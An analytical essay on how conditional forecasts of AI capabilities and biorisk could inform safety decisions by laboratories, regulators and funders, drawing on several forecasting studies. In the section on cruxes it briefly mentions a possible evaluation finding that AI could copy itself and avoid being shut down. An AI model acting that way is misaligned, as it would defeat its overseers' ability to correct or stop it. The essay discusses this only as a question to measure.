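Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, found that some of the most useful material he received explained how the disease worked. These explanations helped officials think through their options, which a probability for future case numbers would not have done. *Telling the Future* (2026), a forecaster's newsletter, argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely.

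The laboratory with the 20% threshold avoided this problem only because we assumed that its safeguard prevents all the damage. If the safeguard prevents a share e of the damage, the laboratory should buy it when

q × e × damage > cost, or q > 0.2/e.

A safeguard that prevents half of the damage is worth buying only if the capability is more than 40% likely. At a forecast of 30%, the laboratory should therefore buy a safeguard that prevents all of the damage but not one that prevents half. A more accurate estimate of q will not help the laboratory much if it has no idea what e is.

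Conditional forecasts can estimate how much a decision would change a risk. A forecaster might say that the chance of a serious incident is 10% if a laboratory buys a safeguard and 20% if it doesn't. The laboratory can then compare the ten-point difference with the safeguard's cost, provided that the safeguard would cause the difference.

### "If" and "because"

A conditional forecast describes the cases in which people choose to act, which may differ from those in which they don't. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if the Democrats do the economy no harm, because voters may elect them when the economy is already bad.

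Laboratories are likely to create the same problem, since they take more precautions with models that look dangerous. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, laboratories add a safeguard to 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the others, and the safeguard always halves the chance of an incident.

| | Chance of an incident with the safeguard | Chance of an incident without it |
|---|---|---|
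| Dangerous models | 10% | 20% |
| Other models | 1% | 2% |
| Models that laboratories choose to treat this way | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| All models, if every laboratory had to do the same | 5.5% | 11% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would say that an incident is 8.2% likely if a laboratory adds a safeguard and 5.6% likely if it doesn't. A regulator who thought the safeguard caused this difference might ban it, even though requiring it would halve the risk.

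The forecaster can avoid the mistake by giving one figure for dangerous models and another for the rest. In practice, many such differences matter at once, and ten yes-or-no differences produce 1,024 combinations. A panel of people could not forecast all of these, but AI forecasters could do it cheaply. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

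Forecasts of a decision's effects are hard to test, because a laboratory either adds a safeguard or doesn't, and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. Prediction markets have the same problem, since they can pay out only on observable events. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which lets them measure the decision's effect directly. Failure in the game would be a clear warning, but success would be only weak evidence that the forecasters can forecast policy, because the game has fixed rules.

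AI forecasters may also struggle to reason from an assumed condition. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster asked to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress gives higher numbers for every question about AI, without working out what would follow if those people were right.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

The biosecurity forecasts show the appeal and the difficulties of conditional questions. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how each of 13 possible AI capabilities would change the chance that humans cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

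In a world where AI helps non-experts synthesise influenza, the experts forecast that the annual risk would drop from 1.25% to 0.4% with strong safeguards. If the safeguards cause that drop, they prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average (0.85% of 100,000). If the capability has only a 10% chance of arriving in time, and the safeguards do nothing without it, the figure falls to 85. A regulator could compare either number with the cost of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which she couldn't do with the baseline forecast of 0.3% alone.

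Another question was about the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The experts' median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test in early 2026. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it in April 2025.

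The experts' answers show how surprising this should have been. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, she could have given the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already her whole baseline of 0.3%. When she learned that it had arrived, she should have raised her forecast to about 1.5%. A government would have needed the conditional forecast as well as the baseline to know that the news mattered for its plans.

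The 1.5% doesn't mean that passing the test would cause the extra risk. AI that matches virologists by early 2026 is probably also good at many other things that could help an attacker, so a company could train a model to fail the test and leave most of the danger in place.

### Whether people update as they say they will

Active Site, a non-profit organisation, later tested directly whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Three of their tasks were central to reconstructing a virus. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% in the group that also had AI.

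Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast these results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at about 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. As in METR's trial of coding tools, the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people.

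The participants also forecast the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, before and after seeing the results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change seems reasonable, because the percentages imply that only about nine novices completed the tasks. The trial made the 15-point benefit forecasters had expected look very unlikely, but it couldn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

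The median's starting value of 0.3% is more surprising, because the survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, and the earlier experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% in that case. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so we can't conclude that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. Still, a planner should be wary of assuming that people will update as much as their conditional forecasts imply.

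The range of opinion narrowed between the two surveys, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and either might have caused the narrowing. No comparison group saw neither, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their forecasts anyway over the three months. The participants were also scientists and forecasters who did not have to act on their answers. An official who has a budget and must persuade a minister may respond quite differently.

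### Two groups that barely moved

People can also study evidence for weeks and hardly change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to find out why. The project recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 sceptics. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

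Sceptics and concerned participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the five-point fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

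Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so we shouldn't expect ordinary officials to be equally hard to persuade.

The participants also searched for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most, focusing on those that would resolve by 2030. In the institute's example of a fairly good crux, a person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. She would lower her forecast to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty by about 5% on average, using the measure of uncertainty that matches the log score.

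One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But the participants' answers implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were even weaker cruxes.

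Capability forecasts could hardly have settled this dispute, because the groups already agreed about capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

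People who disagree this much about the risk may still agree about what to do. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance that most of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. If a precaution would remove the whole risk for 0.05% of the value of what it protects, it is worth taking whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%. If it costs 5% of that value, only the concerned group should want it. A government therefore needs to know what its options cost before it can tell whether the disagreement affects its choice.

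### Forecasts in company and EU rules

The clearest public case of a company acting on a capability forecast came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had relied on what its models could already do. In February it judged that its latest model couldn't automate its researchers' work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, the company still didn't believe in August that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It rated the risk as low and said it hadn't reached the threshold for additional safeguards,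 but it was less confident than before.

By November, METR's estimate of the speed-up was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled. A clear measurement might have taken months, and the models would have kept improving in the meantime. The forecast probably brought the declaration forward, though we can't tell by how much.

This case is some evidence that forecasts can affect important decisions. It is weaker evidence for paying outside forecasters, because the company relied on its own expectations. It is also unclear what the declaration changed, since a company can meet its threshold and then rewrite the policy.

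The European code of practice uses forecasts more routinely, since the companies that sign it must estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk. The European Commission's text lets them base these estimates on surveys and pooled forecasts that they produce with other companies, so outside forecasters could inform company planning. But the code calls for safeguards once a model reaches a tier, so an estimate doesn't oblige a company to do anything early. The estimate helps mainly if someone compares it with how long the safeguards take to build.

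Regulators might make that comparison too, if they had the staff. When the Commission published the code, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that nobody in the EU's AI Office had the job of following frontier AI development and considering its implications for the office's work. They proposed a foresight unit. Without one, companies could submit careful forecasts that officials don't have time to use.

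### Forecasts that alter what they predict

If forecasts influence people, they can change the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule because each expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress might work in the same way by attracting investment and talent, while forecasts of slow progress might discourage both.

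A warning can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose a laboratory will install a safeguard only if a forecaster puts the chance of an incident above 20%, and the safeguard would cut that chance from 30% to 5%. No single number she publishes can be right, because anything above 20% leads the laboratory to install the safeguard, which lowers the chance to 5%, and anything of 20% or less leaves it at 30%.

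A forecast that changes people's behaviour can still be accurate if they respond to it gradually. If publishing a probability q makes the chance of an incident 0.30 − 0.5q, a forecast of 20% is accurate, because 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. But forecasters seldom know the response that precisely, and a single laboratory deciding whether to add a safeguard will not respond so gradually. Forecasters do better to publish both conditional probabilities, 30% without the safeguard and 5% with it. These stay accurate whatever the laboratory decides, and comparing them shows how much the safeguard would reduce the risk.

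Track records are harder to interpret when forecasts change the outcomes they predict. If the forecaster publishes a 30% chance of an incident, the laboratory acts, and no incident occurs, her Brier penalty is 0.09. Someone who said 5% would have a penalty of only 0.0025, although a laboratory that listened to him would have faced six times the risk. Scoring her forecast conditional on the action the laboratory took would remove the unfairness. The problem is smaller for capability forecasts when people respond only by adding safeguards, because most safeguards don't stop the capability from arriving.

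### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A decision-maker could write down her plans before and after she hears a forecast. This takes almost no effort, and it would show how often forecasts change plans. The Forecasting Research Institute's clients could keep such records even if the records had to stay secret. An independent reviewer could read them and publish a count of changed decisions without revealing the decisions themselves. That would answer the complaint about visible results better than a list of agencies the institute has advised.

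Before-and-after records can't rule out that people would have changed their plans anyway. To rule that out, researchers need to decide at random who receives a forecast. One economist who replied to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her field. Suppose 20% of officials would fund a precaution without a forecast and 30% would fund it with one. A trial would need about 290 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few governments make that many similar decisions about AI, but a large funder could run such a trial on its grant applications.

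Showing that forecasts improve decisions is much harder than showing that they change them. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying when the chance of damage is above 20%. If the true chance is 25%, buying it gains an average of 5% of the possible damage, but researchers would need about 300 changed decisions to distinguish that gain clearly from chance. If a forecast changes one official's mind in ten, at least 3,000 officials would have to hear one. Researchers will probably have to show separately that forecasts change decisions and that those forecasts are more accurate than the officials' earlier beliefs.

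A trial could also test the lesson from the pandemic by giving some officials a probability, some an explanation and some both. If the explanation alone improved as many decisions as both together, donors should pay for explanations. If officials did best with conditional forecasts, that would support the direction Rosenberg wants to take his institute.

The economist's easier test is whether researchers in her field use forecasts more in a year's time than they did in April 2026. If they don't, she will count that as evidence for the sceptic. The closure of Coefficient Giving's fund could provide another test. One reader expects that forecasting projects will now compete with other grants under the same criteria, so funders may soon have to say which decisions they expect a forecast to change.
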